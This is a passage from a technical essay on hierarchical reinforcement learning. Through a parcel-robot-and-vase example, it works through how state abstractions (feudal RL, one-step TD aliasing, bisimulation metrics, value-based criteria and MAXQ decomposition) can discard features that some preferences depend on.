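The designer can only add a penalty to the hall option. Any penalty above 2 sends the robot through the side passage on every trip, and whether this helps depends on $q$, the fraction of trips on which the vase is present. The average ground reward per trip rises from $-14$ to $-6$ if the vase is always present and from $-7$ to $-6$ if it is present on 30% of trips, but falls from $-5$ to $-6$ if it is present on 10%. A penalty of $10q$ matches the average vase penalty in the ground reward, but the designer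 then has to estimate $q$ and update the penalty whenever $q$ changes.

The algorithm in *Realizable Abstractions* (Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti, 2025) can do some of this revision. It starts from an abstract model whose rewards may be far too optimistic and corrects the model by sampling in the ground problem. A model that lists the hall at $-4$ is optimistic in this sense. Corrections of this kind could bring the figure for the hall closer to its true average, but because the algorithm takes $\phi$ as given, they couldn't give the manager separate figures for halls with and without a vase.

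### A manager with only one option

Suppose the manager again has the full ground reward and the vase is always there, but the manager's only option at this point is "go to B". The worker minimises steps, so it goes through the hall. The manager correctly learns that the option earns $-14$. If the designer raised the penalty to 996, the manager would correctly learn $-1{,}000$ instead. Neither value affects what the robot does, because the manager has no other option to compare with this one.

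The worker's reward is what matters here. Klissarov and colleagues describe a common way to train options, in which each option has its own reward, sometimes called a pseudo-reward, internal to the agent and separate from the environment's reward. For "go to B", the obvious reward is a bonus for arriving and a penalty for each step. The worker observes the vase, but this reward has no term for it.

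If the worker received the ground reward instead, it would take the side passage when a vase stood in the hall and the hall otherwise. With a vase on one trip in ten, this single option would average $-4.2$, as much as an informed manager could achieve with two options, even though the manager's state would be unchanged. An agent can therefore act on a conditional preference that its manager cannot hold, provided that some level both observes the relevant feature and is rewarded for acting on it. Constraints on the worker could have a similar effect.

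### A charge that arrives late

Even when the manager receives the ground reward and can choose either route, it can learn the wrong lesson if the penalty arrives after the option that caused it. Suppose the caretaker puts out a vase before every trip, but breaking it brings no immediate penalty. Once the robot is in room B, the manager chooses a "hand over" option, during which an inspector checks the hall and deducts 10 if the vase is broken. By then the manager's state is "room B, parcel on the robot", whichever route the robot took.

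Many agents learn by one-step temporal-difference learning, or one-step TD. After each choice, the agent adds the reward it has just received to its current estimate for the next state, and moves its estimate for the choice towards this sum. Using one estimate to improve another in this way is known as bootstrapping. Let $h$ be the share of trips that go through the hall. The estimate for "room B, parcel on the robot" settles at $-10h$, because it averages over trips of both kinds. Leaving out the steps of the handover, which are the same either way, the estimates for the two routes become

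$$Q(\text{hall}) = -4 - 10h, \qquad Q(\text{side}) = -6 - 10h.$$

Both routes get the same share of the damage, so the hall looks better by 2 for any $h$. A method that waits for the full return, the sum of all rewards that actually follow a choice, gives the right figures.

| Share of trips through the hall | Hall, one-step | Side, one-step | Hall, full return | Side, full return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
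| 5% | −4.5 | −6.5 | −14 | −6 |
| 50% | −9 | −11 | −14 | −6 |
| 95% | −13.5 | −15.5 | −14 | −6 |

A manager that learns by one-step TD settles on the hall and earns $-14$ per trip when it could have earned $-6$. More data doesn't correct this. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments* (2022) proves that Q-learning, a one-step method, still converges when the state isn't Markov, but the values it converges to solve an equation with averaged rewards and transitions.

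Full returns also have limits. They restore only the average penalty for each route, so if the vase is there on just 10% of trips, the returns are $-5$ and $-6$, and the manager goes back to the hall. They are also noisier, because they add up the effects of everything that happens after the choice.

### Aliasing and the Markov property

The one-step estimates are wrong because $\phi$ aliases two situations in room B that lead to different rewards. The abstract state "room B, parcel on the robot" isn't Markov, because adding the previous option would make the inspector's deduction exactly predictable.

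*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Vereecken, Dickens and Russo, 2026) gives a five-state example with the same structure. The agent's previous action determines whether an action taken from the merged state always or never leads to a particular next state, and whether it earns 0 or 1.

An abstract model needs weights for the states it merges, and one-step TD in effect sets them itself. Abel points out that abstraction turns a fully observable problem into a partially observable one, in which the abstract states are the observations. *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy* (Allen, Kirtland and colleagues, 2024) shows that one-step TD in such a problem computes the values of an averaged model, which weights each hidden state by how often it lies behind the observation under the agent's current policy.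 In the paper's example maze, the colour of the first square, blue or red, determines which way the agent should turn at a distant junction. The averaged model predicts that going up at the junction reaches the goal half the time, although it always does after blue and never does after red.

Methods between the two extremes exist. TD($\lambda$) mixes short and long returns, with $\lambda = 0$ giving one-step TD and $\lambda = 1$ the full return. For the parcel robot, the inspector's actual deduction enters the estimate for a route with weight $\lambda$, and the rest comes from the shared estimate for room B. The shared part cancels when the manager compares the routes:

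$$Q^\lambda(\text{hall}) - Q^\lambda(\text{side}) = 2 - 10\lambda.$$

The manager takes the side passage when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. If the deduction comes in the fifth option after the choice of route, and the states in between are merged in the same way, the weight falls to $\lambda^5$, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 0.72.

The estimates agree for every $\lambda$ when the state is Markov, so a disagreement between them is a sign that it is not. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy produces a disagreement, almost every policy does. The exceptions can matter in practice. A manager that always takes the hall gets $-14$ from both methods and has no side-passage trips on which they could differ, so it needs to try the other route occasionally to reveal the problem. Allen and colleagues also construct a puzzle in which every observation has an expected return of zero. The estimates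 then agree under every policy, even though the observations omit information the agent needs. Adding one bit of random memory was almost always enough to reveal the problem. Because the method compares estimates of reward, it cannot detect a problem with a vase that carries no penalty.

Losing the Markov property is not harmful in itself. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) proves that, under standard conditions on learning, Q-learning reaches the optimal values if and only if merged histories have the same optimal value for each action. In one of its test problems, one of two merged states has a 50% chance of leading back to the same block and the other has no chance, but their optimal values are equal, and Q-learning found them. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) likewise requires only that the merged states can approximately represent the values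 and optimal policies, no matter how strongly the process depends on its history. The robot's states in room B fail Majeed's condition because one is worth $-10$ and the other 0. Without the inspector, both would be worth the same, and one-step learning would work perfectly for a reward that ignores the vase.

A short memory can fix some of these cases. Cipollone and colleagues let the abstract model depend on the previous abstract state as well as the current one, because where an agent can go from a region depends on where it entered. Their options end as soon as the agent leaves a block, so the hall and the side passage would each be a separate block, and in room B the previous block would identify the route. They go back only one block because they judge that earlier blocks matter much less and that including them would make the model cumbersome. If the robot crossed another room before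 the inspection, the previous block would no longer identify the route.

### Feudal reinforcement learning

Designers sometimes deliberately limit what reaches each level. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, from the early 1990s, Dayan and Hinton described a hierarchy with several layers of managers and tested it on a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on, with a manager for each region. A manager orders the level below either to move to a neighbouring region or to search for the goal within the current one. Two principles, reward hiding and information hiding, determine what each level receives.

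Reward hiding applies to the lower levels. A manager rewards its sub-manager for carrying out an order, whether or not the order served the manager's own task. A sub-manager that fails to carry out the order gets no reward, even if its actions happened to serve that task. The sub-manager can therefore learn to do small tasks well while the managers above it are still giving mistaken orders.

Information hiding works in both directions. A sub-manager has no access to the task its manager received from above. A manager observes the state only at the level of detail at which it sets tasks, and has no access to the choices the level below made to carry them out.

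However, Dayan and Hinton write that a manager needs to know both when its order has been satisfied and "some measure of the actual cost to the system". Whether a vase can affect the manager's choices depends on what this measure includes. In their maze, the measure was the length of the path. The same measure would give the parcel robot's manager costs of 4 and 6, so the manager would send the robot through the hall. A measure that included breakages would give the manager the averages instead.

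In the maze experiment, a manager also updated its estimates only when all the levels below it had followed instructions, a rule that can keep these penalties from affecting the estimates. Under this rule, if the parcel robot's manager orders the side passage but the worker goes into the hall and breaks the vase, the manager's estimates don't change.

A choice that depends on the vase requires both observing it and having an incentive to protect it, and the two principles together assign these to different levels. The worker observes the vase but gets no reward for sparing it, while the manager may be penalized if it breaks but doesn't observe it. If the manager ordered the worker through the hall and the worker turned aside to protect the vase, the worker would earn nothing.

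Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that hiding information can hurt performance, since a sub-manager with information about the larger task could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. But if every level had all the information, each would face a state space as large as the whole problem. They were more concerned that the task is not Markov at the higher levels, which they warned can make it insoluble. They suggested detecting such cases and switching to a finer resolution. In their maze of 32 by 32 squares, the harm was slight. The feudal system started more slowly than ordinary Q-learning and then learned much faster, with a few poor moves that they traced to the way they had divided the space.

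In a later design, described in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017) train the manager on the environment's reward alone. The worker maximises that same reward plus $\alpha$ times a reward for moving in the direction the manager has set. They call this a "softer approach" than the original reward hiding. Suppose the parcel robot's manager orders the hall and obeying earns the worker a bonus of $\alpha$. With a vase in the way, the worker gets $-14 + \alpha$ for obeying and $-6$ for disobeying, so it disobeys if $\alpha$ is below 8. With an empty hall, it always obeys. A low $\alpha$ therefore lets the worker add a condition missing from the manager's order, which is to take the hall only if no vase is in the way.

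This protection weakens when the deduction comes late. Vezhnevets and colleagues allow the worker a lower discount factor than the manager, so it can focus on immediate rewards. At a discount factor of 0.95, a deduction of 10 that arrives 50 steps later counts for about 0.8. The two extra steps of the side passage reduce the worker's return by about 1.6, so it would go through the hall even without a bonus for obeying.

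The claim that a manager can care only about what its abstract state keeps is therefore too strong. If the ground reward includes a penalty and the learning method credits it to the right option, the manager can form a preference based on the average penalty. Otherwise, a designer can give the manager a blanket preference by attaching a penalty to the option. If there is another route, either preference can keep the robot out of the hall altogether. But to prefer the side passage only when the hall contains a vase, the manager needs a state, or a memory that stands in for it, that distinguishes a hall with a vase from one without.

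## What bisimulation and value-based abstractions discard

So far the parcel robot's designer has chosen $\phi$ by hand and left out the vase. Designers can also compute $\phi$ from the decision problem, by merging ground states whose differences are irrelevant under some criterion. Most of the standard criteria guarantee that the agent loses little or no reward. But each guarantee applies only to the reward used to compute $\phi$. It doesn't cover a preference that this reward omits, and some criteria drop features that the reward does include.

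### Bisimulation

Givan, Dean and Greig compared several notions of equivalent states in 2003 and settled on stochastic bisimulation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, restate their definition. Two states $s$ and $s'$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$ and every block $C$,

$$r(s,a) = r(s',a) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(C \mid s,a) = P(C \mid s',a).$$

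This is circular, because the blocks it mentions are the ones it defines. Several groupings can satisfy it, and "bisimulation" means the coarsest. An algorithm finds it by repeated splitting:

1. Put all states in one block.
2. Separate states whose rewards differ for some action.
3. Separate states that have different chances of reaching some block.
4. Repeat step 3 until no block splits.

In the parcel robot example, the robot moves one cell at a time and the reward includes breakage. Moving onto the vase's spot gives a reward of −11 if the vase is whole and −1 if it is broken, so step 2 separates those two states. The next round separates the corresponding states one cell further back, because the same move now leads to different blocks. The splits spread to every cell from which the robot can still reach the vase. A breakage penalty of 0.001 would produce the same blocks as a penalty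 of 10.

If the robot can never return to the hall, the abstraction still merges the states where the vase is whole and where it is broken, even with the penalty, because no future reward depends on the difference. A designer who wants the vase to be whole at the end of the day, regardless of who might break it, has to reward that separately.

Without the penalty, every step costs 1 whatever the condition of the vase, and the vase doesn't affect where the robot or the parcel goes. Breaking it only changes the ground state from one member of a block to another, so step 3 doesn't split that block. The abstraction drops the vase and still fully satisfies its guarantee. If the shards slowed the robot down, bisimulation would keep the vase's condition, since it would affect the number of steps.

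With a constant reward, the algorithm stops immediately with all states in one block, because every action leads to that block with probability 1 and step 2 finds no differences. Ferns and colleagues give an example with four states and one action, in which only one state can earn a reward. If that reward is zero, all four states merge. If it is even slightly positive, that state gets its own block, and two of the others stay together only if they have exactly the same chance of reaching it. Similarly, if the robot received a reward of −1 on every step forever, and delivering the parcel neither earned a reward nor ended the run, bisimulation would drop the parcel along with the vase. Methods that learn an abstraction before there is any reward therefore need some other criterion.

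Even when a feature affects the reward, the abstraction may keep only the size of its effect. Suppose that on some days a lamp stands in the vase's place, and breaking it also carries a penalty of 10. The two situations have equal rewards and lead to equivalent states, so bisimulation merges them. The manager can still avoid breaking either object, but if the owner later decides that the lamp matters more, the manager's state doesn't show which of the two is in the hall.

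### Coarser criteria

Designers who want a smaller abstraction can compare values instead of rewards and transitions. The value $Q^*(s,o)$ is the expected return from choosing $o$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Li, Walsh and Littman proved in 2006 that five criteria for merging states can be ordered, and Abel sets out this ordering, from bisimulation to a criterion that compares only the best action. Each criterion allows every merge that the previous one allows, and sometimes more.

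The table applies each criterion to two states that differ only in whether the vase is broken. It treats options as actions and assumes that the designer merges as much as the criterion allows. In the first three cases, the robot is in room A with one parcel to deliver and can choose between the hall and the 6-step side passage. In the last case, the robot is already in room B, and an inspector will deduct 10 during the handover if the vase is broken.

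| Merged states must share | No penalty | Penalty 10, hall takes 4 steps | Penalty 10, hall takes 7 steps | Deduction during handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and chances of reaching each block (bisimulation) | drops vase | keeps vase | keeps vase | keeps vase |
| Action values under every policy | drops vase | keeps vase | keeps vase | keeps vase |
| Optimal action values | drops vase | keeps vase | keeps vase | keeps vase |
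| Best action and its value | drops vase | keeps vase | drops vase | keeps vase |
| Best action only | drops vase | keeps vase | drops vase | drops vase |

With the 4-step hall, the best route depends on whether the vase is whole, so every criterion keeps the vase. With the 7-step hall, the hall route is worth $-17$ if the vase is whole and $-7$ if it is broken, while the side passage is worth $-6$ either way. The side passage is best in both cases and its value doesn't change, so both best-action criteria can drop the vase despite its penalty of 10. The criterion based on optimal action values must keep it because the value of the hall route changes.

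Discarding the vase's condition does no harm while the side passage is open. Suppose builders then close the passage, and the only alternative to the hall is a 12-step walk through the garden. The robot should now take the garden if the vase is whole and the hall if it is broken, but the manager can't tell which. If the manager plans with averages, it chooses the hall if the vase is whole on fewer than half of the robot's trips. The abstraction was correct for a world where the passage never closes. If the designer's model had included closures, even the best-action criteria would have kept the vase's condition for when the passage was closed.

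*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) describes a small world with the same structure. Its state has a position $(X, Y)$, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and the agent does best never to take it. The counter affects neither the reward for any action nor the way to the goal. An abstraction that matches optimal action values keeps the colour and the position, one that matches the best action and its value keeps only the position, and one that matches the best action alone keeps only $X$. The last two drop the colour because it affects the penalty for an action the agent would never take, just as the vase affects the penalty for a hall the robot never uses.

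Standard planning in the smaller world produced a suboptimal policy when the abstraction kept only $X$. The last column of the table shows how this can happen. In room B the best option is to hand over the parcel whatever the robot has broken, so the best-action criterion merges two states with values $-10$ and 0. As in the earlier inspector example, a manager that learns from one-step estimates then assigns the same penalty to both routes and chooses the hall. Taking the side passage would be a good abstract policy, but methods that compare merged values may miss it. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search over policies directly may still work.

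For the other four criteria, planning in the abstract problem gives a policy that is optimal in the ground problem. Q-learning also finds an optimal policy under the first three. When merged states share only the best action and its value, Q-learning's estimates may never converge unless the agent gathers data with a fixed policy, although the actions with the highest estimates are still optimal. In all these results, "optimal" means optimal for the reward used to compute the abstraction, which is why the first column contains no exceptions.

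### Faint and distant preferences

Exact bisimulation is fragile, because a tiny difference in a measured probability is enough to separate two states. Ferns and colleagues therefore replaced the yes-or-no test with a distance, the bisimulation metric. In the unweighted form that Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, use for comparison, it satisfies

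$$d(s,s') = \max_a \Big[\, |r(s,a) - r(s',a)| + \gamma\, W_d\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P(\cdot \mid s',a)\big) \Big].$$

$W_d$ is the Wasserstein (or Kantorovich) distance between the two distributions of next states. It is the smallest average distance, measured by $d$, that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. When each action has only one possible outcome, it is the distance between the two outcomes. Bisimilar states are at distance 0 under $d$. For other pairs, *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025) restates the bound $|V^*(s) - V^*(s')| \le d(s,s')$, so states that are close together have similar optimal values.

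Consider two states that differ only in whether the vase is whole, and let breaking it carry a penalty of $w$. Assume that moves always succeed and that nobody but the robot touches the vase. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the two states when the robot must take at least $k$ steps before the step that breaks the vase.

- At $k = 0$, stepping onto the spot gives rewards that differ by $w$. Both vases are then broken, so the next states are identical and add nothing. Other moves only delay the difference. Hence $d_0 = w$.
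- At $k \ge 1$, no move gives different rewards yet. The move towards the vase leads to the pair of states that are furthest apart, at distance $d_{k-1}$. Hence $d_k = \gamma\, d_{k-1}$.

Together these give

$$d_k = \gamma^k w.$$

With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $k = 20$, the factor $\gamma^k$ is about 0.358. A vase with a penalty of 10 keeps the two states 3.58 apart, while a penalty of 0.5, say for scuffing a skirting board, keeps them only 0.18 apart. If the designer merges states that are less than 0.2 apart, the abstraction preserves the distinction for the vase but not for the scuff. At this threshold, it loses the scuff at 18 or more steps away and the vase at 77 or more. A manager that commits to a route 80 steps in advance therefore can't account for either penalty.

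This hardly affects the agent's discounted return, because a penalty of 10 that arrives 77 steps later lowers it by less than 0.2. But the owner may mind a broken vase just as much whether the robot chose its route a minute or an hour earlier. Zurek and colleagues point out that designers often discount for mathematical convenience, not because the problem requires it. In that case, the distance at which the abstraction drops the vase is a side effect of a choice made for convenience.

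The threshold also has to suit the scale of the metric. Ferns and colleagues suggest weights of $1-\gamma$ on rewards and $\gamma$ on transitions, which here divides every distance by 20, so a threshold of 0.01 would be equivalent to 0.2 on the unweighted scale. Their method picks seed states and groups the states within $\varepsilon$ of each. On the unweighted scale, it guarantees that a cluster's value is within $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of each member's value. This bound is 8 for $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 0.95$, nearly the full penalty for one vase.

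Whether a faint preference survives can also depend on arbitrary choices. When clusters are formed around seeds, two states 0.18 apart may fall into different clusters if one is within 0.2 of a seed and the other is just outside that range. Abel describes an alternative that rounds each optimal action value up to a multiple of some width. With a width of 1, values of $-5.9$ and $-5.1$ fall into the same bin, while $-6.05$ and $-5.95$ fall into different ones. The abstraction can therefore erase a preference that rests on a larger difference in value than one it preserves elsewhere.

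Zurek and colleagues remove the discount by defining the distance through a game between two players. Setting $\gamma = 1$ in the equation for $d$ doesn't work, because any constant of at least $w$ then solves it for the vase. In the game, a challenger picks one of the two states and an action there, trying to expose a difference in reward. A matcher replies with an action in the other state and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The challenger collects the difference in reward at every round, and the distance is the total when both play well. For the vase this total is $w$, however far away the robot is, so a threshold of 0.2 would keep both the vase and the scuff.

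But the undiscounted distance can be infinite. If one state leads to a world where the hall gets a new vase before every trip and another leads to a world where it never does, the challenger can collect the difference on every trip, and the total grows without limit. Zurek and colleagues study which decision problems avoid this, and propose one-directional versions of the distance that are finite more often.

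### Distances that depend on the policy

The metric takes a maximum over all actions, including ones a sensible agent would never choose. For a single undiscounted trip with the 4-step hall, it puts the two conditions of the vase 10 apart, although their optimal values differ by only 2 because the robot can take the side passage. Zurek and colleagues call the maximum overly pessimistic for evaluating or improving one particular policy, but the pessimism is useful for preserving the manager's reasons for avoiding the hall.

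The $\pi$-bisimulation metric, an alternative that is easier to compute, compares the average rewards and next states that one policy $\pi$ produces. If the robot always takes the side passage, the states with the vase whole and broken are at distance 0, even with the penalty of 10 in the reward. If it takes the hall on a fraction $h$ of single trips, the distance is $10h$, or 0.5 when $h$ is 5%. So the better an agent learns to protect the vase, the less reason it has, by this metric, to represent the vase.

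Some deep-learning agents use this distance to train their encoders, the networks that turn observations into compact states. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) explains that training typically minimises the squared difference between the distance between two encodings and the $\pi$-bisimulation distance between the underlying states. An encoder that fit this target perfectly would give the two conditions of the vase identical codes once the robot stopped using the hall. If the side passage later closed, the agent would have to relearn the distinction, probably from the experience of breaking vases.

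Averaging can also hide a difference that matters on every trip. Suppose the hall has two lanes, the vase stands in one, and the policy picks a lane at random. The average reward is $(-14 - 4)/2 = -9$ whichever lane holds the vase. For a single trip, the $\pi$-bisimulation distance between "vase on the left" and "vase on the right" is therefore 0, although the robot should choose opposite lanes in the two states. The original metric compares the states lane by lane and gives a distance of 10.

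*Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects to comparing averages for much the same reason and proposes averaging the reward differences over pairs of actions instead, which gives 5 in the example. But if the policy draws the two actions independently, the term is also 5 when either state is compared with itself, so it can't distinguish the lanes on its own.

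### Several rewards at once

A designer who knows in advance which rewards matter can build one abstraction for all of them. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, give an algorithm that starts from any grouping of states and finds the coarsest refinement in which states in the same block have the same chances of reaching each block. To cover several rewards, the designer starts by grouping states only if they agree on every reward for every action.

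The resulting abstraction also works for any weighted sum of the listed rewards, since merged states match on each term. A designer who is unsure how much a vase should count can therefore list "breaks the vase" as a separate reward and choose its weight later, or start the weight at zero and raise it.

Computing one abstraction per reward and overlaying them isn't enough. Suppose the hall may contain a vase, a lamp or both, breaking either one lowers the reward by 1.5, and taking the side passage yields 2 less reward than crossing an empty hall. Each morning one of two caretakers tosses a coin to decide how to arrange the hall. Ann puts out both objects or neither, while Ben puts out exactly one. The manager observes the hall before it chooses a route.

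The vase's reward alone doesn't distinguish a morning with Ann from a morning with Ben, because there is a vase half the time with either. The lamp's reward doesn't distinguish them either, so the overlaid abstraction merges the two mornings. With both rewards in force, the mornings have different values. With Ann, the robot incurs no extra penalty half the time and a penalty of 2 otherwise, when it takes the side passage, for an average of 1. With Ben, the penalty is always 1.5, since one object isn't worth the detour. Refining the two rewards together keeps Ann and Ben separate, because they have different chances of producing a hall with both objects.

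The drawback is a larger state space. If ten independent yes-or-no features each get their own reward, and all of them can still affect the robot's total reward, the refinement keeps all $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. Wolfe and Barto (2006), in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*, try to combine the strengths of two approaches: learning models of rewards and transitions over abstract states, and learning compact models of value quickly from data.

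If the designer can't list the rewards, they can sample tasks. Walsh and colleagues' algorithm solves a set of source tasks, finds which features matter in each, and keeps any feature that matters in at least one. The guarantees for the individual criteria then carry over to new tasks, provided the sample is large. Walsh and colleagues warn that the chosen features may not be sufficient if the sample is small or the target task is rare. If 1% of tasks penalise breaking the vase, a random sample of 100 tasks contains none of them with probability $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. With 300 tasks, the probability is about 5%. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* also gives guarantees relative to a distribution of tasks, so a preference that is rare in that distribution may go unprotected.

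*Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also extends the metric to many tasks, each written in linear temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time such as "deliver the parcel and never break the vase". The agent receives the environment's reward plus an extra reward when it satisfies the formula. The vase therefore affects the reward in any task whose formula mentions it, but someone must first define "the vase is broken" as a term that formulas can use.

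The generalised metric from 2025 compares states from different decision problems, so a designer could use such a distance to compare the same state before and after a change in the reward. By the same reasoning as above, if the designer added a penalty $w$ to a world with a whole vase, a state $k$ steps from the penalty would move by $\gamma^k w$. This distance shows how much the new preference could change the state's value, but computing it requires a model that includes the vase.

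### Preferences added after the abstraction is fixed

Suppose the designer computes $\phi$ by bisimulation and the owner then asks for something new. If the new reward is constant within each block, the manager can satisfy the request without loss. The blocks still predict where each action leads, so $\phi$ is also a bisimulation for the new reward, and the manager only has to plan again. A request to deliver to room C before room B would work this way if the manager's state already contained the rooms and the parcels.

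Value-based abstractions are less reusable than bisimulation. For example, one loading bay sends parcels to an office and another sends them to a storeroom, and either delivery earns 5 points. A designer who matches optimal action values can merge the bays, even if the manager's state keeps the office and the storeroom apart. If the owner then adds 3 points for deliveries to the office, the bays are worth 8 and 5, but the manager has one value for both. Bisimulation would not have merged them, because they lead to different blocks.

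A new penalty for breaking the vase is even harder, because it varies within a block under either kind of abstraction. If the manager receives the ground reward, it can learn the average penalty for each route, as before, but more data will only make that average more precise. To make the route depend on the vase, the designer has to return to the ground states, split the existing blocks wherever the new reward differs, and run the refinement again. This can double the number of blocks in the part of the world from which the robot can still reach the vase.

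The refinement needs a ground model, or ground data from which to estimate one. If the robot has stored only the manager's log, data from old trips won't help, because trips that broke a vase left the same entries as trips through an empty hall. The designer then has to send the robot out again with a sensor that records the vase.

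## When the upper level may safely drop a variable

Bisimulation and the value-based criteria treat an option as one more action. A hierarchy lets the designer simplify further, because a variable can matter within a subtask without affecting the choice between subtasks. The designer can then keep the variable in the subtask and drop it from the upper level. Researchers have worked out conditions under which this is safe, by which they mean that the agent still performs well as measured by the reward it receives.

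### Splitting a value between levels

MAXQ, the framework mentioned earlier that breaks a task into subtasks, gives each subtask a stopping condition and a list of actions, which can be primitive actions or further subtasks. The top subtask, Root, is the whole problem. For a subtask $i$, the value of choosing $a$ in state $s$ is

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a).$$

$V(a,s)$ is the expected reward while $a$ runs. $C(i,s,a)$, the completion function, is the expected reward from when $a$ ends until $i$ finishes. If $a$ is itself a subtask, its value splits in the same way, and so on down to the primitive actions.

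Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, illustrates this with a taxi problem that has no fuel. The taxi moves on a 5-by-5 grid. A passenger waits at one of four marked squares and wants to go to one of the same four. Every action costs 1, delivery earns 20, and trying to pick up or put down the passenger in the wrong place costs 10. Root calls the subtasks Get and Put, and each of these calls Navigate to reach a marked square. In a 1999 draft of the same paper, Dietterich works through a state in which the taxi is one move away from the passenger:

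$$\underbrace{-1}_{\text{move north}} + \underbrace{0}_{\text{finish Navigate}} + \underbrace{(-1)}_{\text{finish Get}} + \underbrace{12}_{\text{finish Root}} = 10.$$

The value of 12 is the reward of 20 for delivery minus 8 for the eight remaining actions. It depends only on where the passenger starts and wants to go, and the penalty for moving north is the same everywhere. No single term depends on the whole state, although the total does.

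This arrangement gives a MAXQ manager information that a feudal manager lacks. Dietterich points out that each level of the feudal system chooses by its own table, whereas a MAXQ subtask adds its children's current estimates to its own. Suppose the parcel robot has one parcel to deliver and incurs the penalty of 10 for breaking the vase. The hall's value is $-14$ if the vase is whole and $-4$ if it is broken, and the side passage's value is $-6$. Nothing remains to be done after either route, so Root's own table contains only zeros and can omit the vase variable. Root still chooses the side passage exactly when the vase is whole, because the hall subtask's estimate depends on the vase's condition.

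A manager whose abstract state omits the vase can still take it into account, but only if the workers observe the vase, the reward penalises breaking it, and the manager gets fresh estimates from the workers before each choice. Unless those estimates count as part of the abstract state, this is an exception to the claim that a manager's preferences can depend only on what that state keeps.

### The five conditions

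The split takes more memory. The taxi problem has 500 states: 25 squares, 5 places where the passenger can be (including inside the taxi) and 4 destinations. Ordinary Q-learning stores 3,000 values, one for each of 6 actions in each state. MAXQ without abstraction stores 14,000, mostly because it keeps separate values for each of Navigate's four targets. Dietterich gives five conditions under which the designer can shrink these tables.

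- **Max Node Irrelevance.** A subtask can ignore a variable that affects neither the rewards its actions earn nor where and when they leave the other variables. This must hold for every policy that the subtasks below it might follow. Navigate can ignore the passenger's position and destination.
- **Leaf Irrelevance.** The table for a primitive action can ignore a variable that doesn't affect its expected reward. A move always costs 1, so it needs a single number.
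- **Result Distribution Irrelevance.** When a parent stores the value of finishing its task after a child stops, it can ignore a variable that doesn't affect where the child ends up. Get always ends at the passenger's square, wherever the taxi started.
- **Termination.** If a child's success always completes the parent's task too, the completion value is zero and the parent needn't store it. Once Put succeeds, Root is finished.
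- **Shielding.** A subtask needs no values for states in which it can't run because it, or a subtask above it on every path from Root, has already stopped. Put can't run while the passenger is outside the taxi.

| Stored values | Without abstraction | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for each of four moves | 2,000 | 4 |
| Reward for picking up and putting down | 1,000 | 4 |
| Finishing Navigate after a move | 8,000 | 400 |
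| Finishing Get after Navigate or a pick-up | 1,000 | 104 |
| Finishing Put after Navigate or a put-down | 1,000 | 104 |
| Finishing Root after Get or Put | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

Dietterich proves that under all five conditions MAXQ-Q, a version of Q-learning for these tables, still converges with probability 1 to a kind of optimum described below. In *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, he contrasts this with feudal learning, where he writes that Dayan and Hinton introduced abstraction unsafely. Their abstraction left each level with a partially observable problem, so they could offer no formal convergence results.

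Dropping variables can also speed up learning. Dietterich tested a harder taxi problem in which 20% of moves take the taxi sideways and the passenger changes destination with probability 0.3 soon after being picked up. With abstraction, MAXQ-Q reached the best performance its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and ordinary Q-learning took roughly twice as long to match it. Without abstraction, MAXQ-Q converged more slowly than ordinary Q-learning.

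Navigate can safely ignore the passenger's destination when it picks a move, because it has its own target. But that target may go out of date if the passenger changes destination before the taxi arrives. In Dietterich's experiment, the hierarchical agent was slow to respond to such changes, and ordinary Q-learning eventually did better. The problem disappeared when Dietterich let the agent gradually shift to making a new choice at every step.

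Some problems have no variables to drop. In a large maze where every feature was relevant, Dietterich's hierarchy had to store 52,043 values, while ordinary Q-learning stored fewer than 16,704. The hierarchy still learned about ten times faster than Q-learning.

### Funnels and the root

Max Node Irrelevance tends to produce the opposite of the parcel example, in which the manager has the coarse view and the worker has the detailed one. If a variable affects the rewards that a child earns, it also affects the parent's choice among its children. Nodes closer to Root therefore need more variables, and Dietterich says that the condition helps most at the lower levels.

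Near the top of the hierarchy, the savings come mainly from what Dietterich calls funnel actions, which take the world from many possible states to a few. Get is a funnel, and so is an action that brings a robot to a doorway from anywhere in a room. Root can drop the taxi's position before Get, because the taxi ends up in the same place wherever it started.

With discounting, Root can no longer ignore the taxi's starting square, because the time of arrival matters as well as the place. Suppose the rest of the taxi's task is worth 12 when Get ends. With $\gamma = 0.95$, that is worth $0.95^2 \times 12 \approx 10.8$ at the start of Get if Get takes two steps, and $0.95^8 \times 12 \approx 8.0$ if it takes eight. Storing a separate value for each starting square raises Root's 16 values to $25 \times 4 \times 4 = 400$ and the overall total from 632 to 1,208. Dietterich therefore calls this form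 of abstraction rarely useful for discounted reward.

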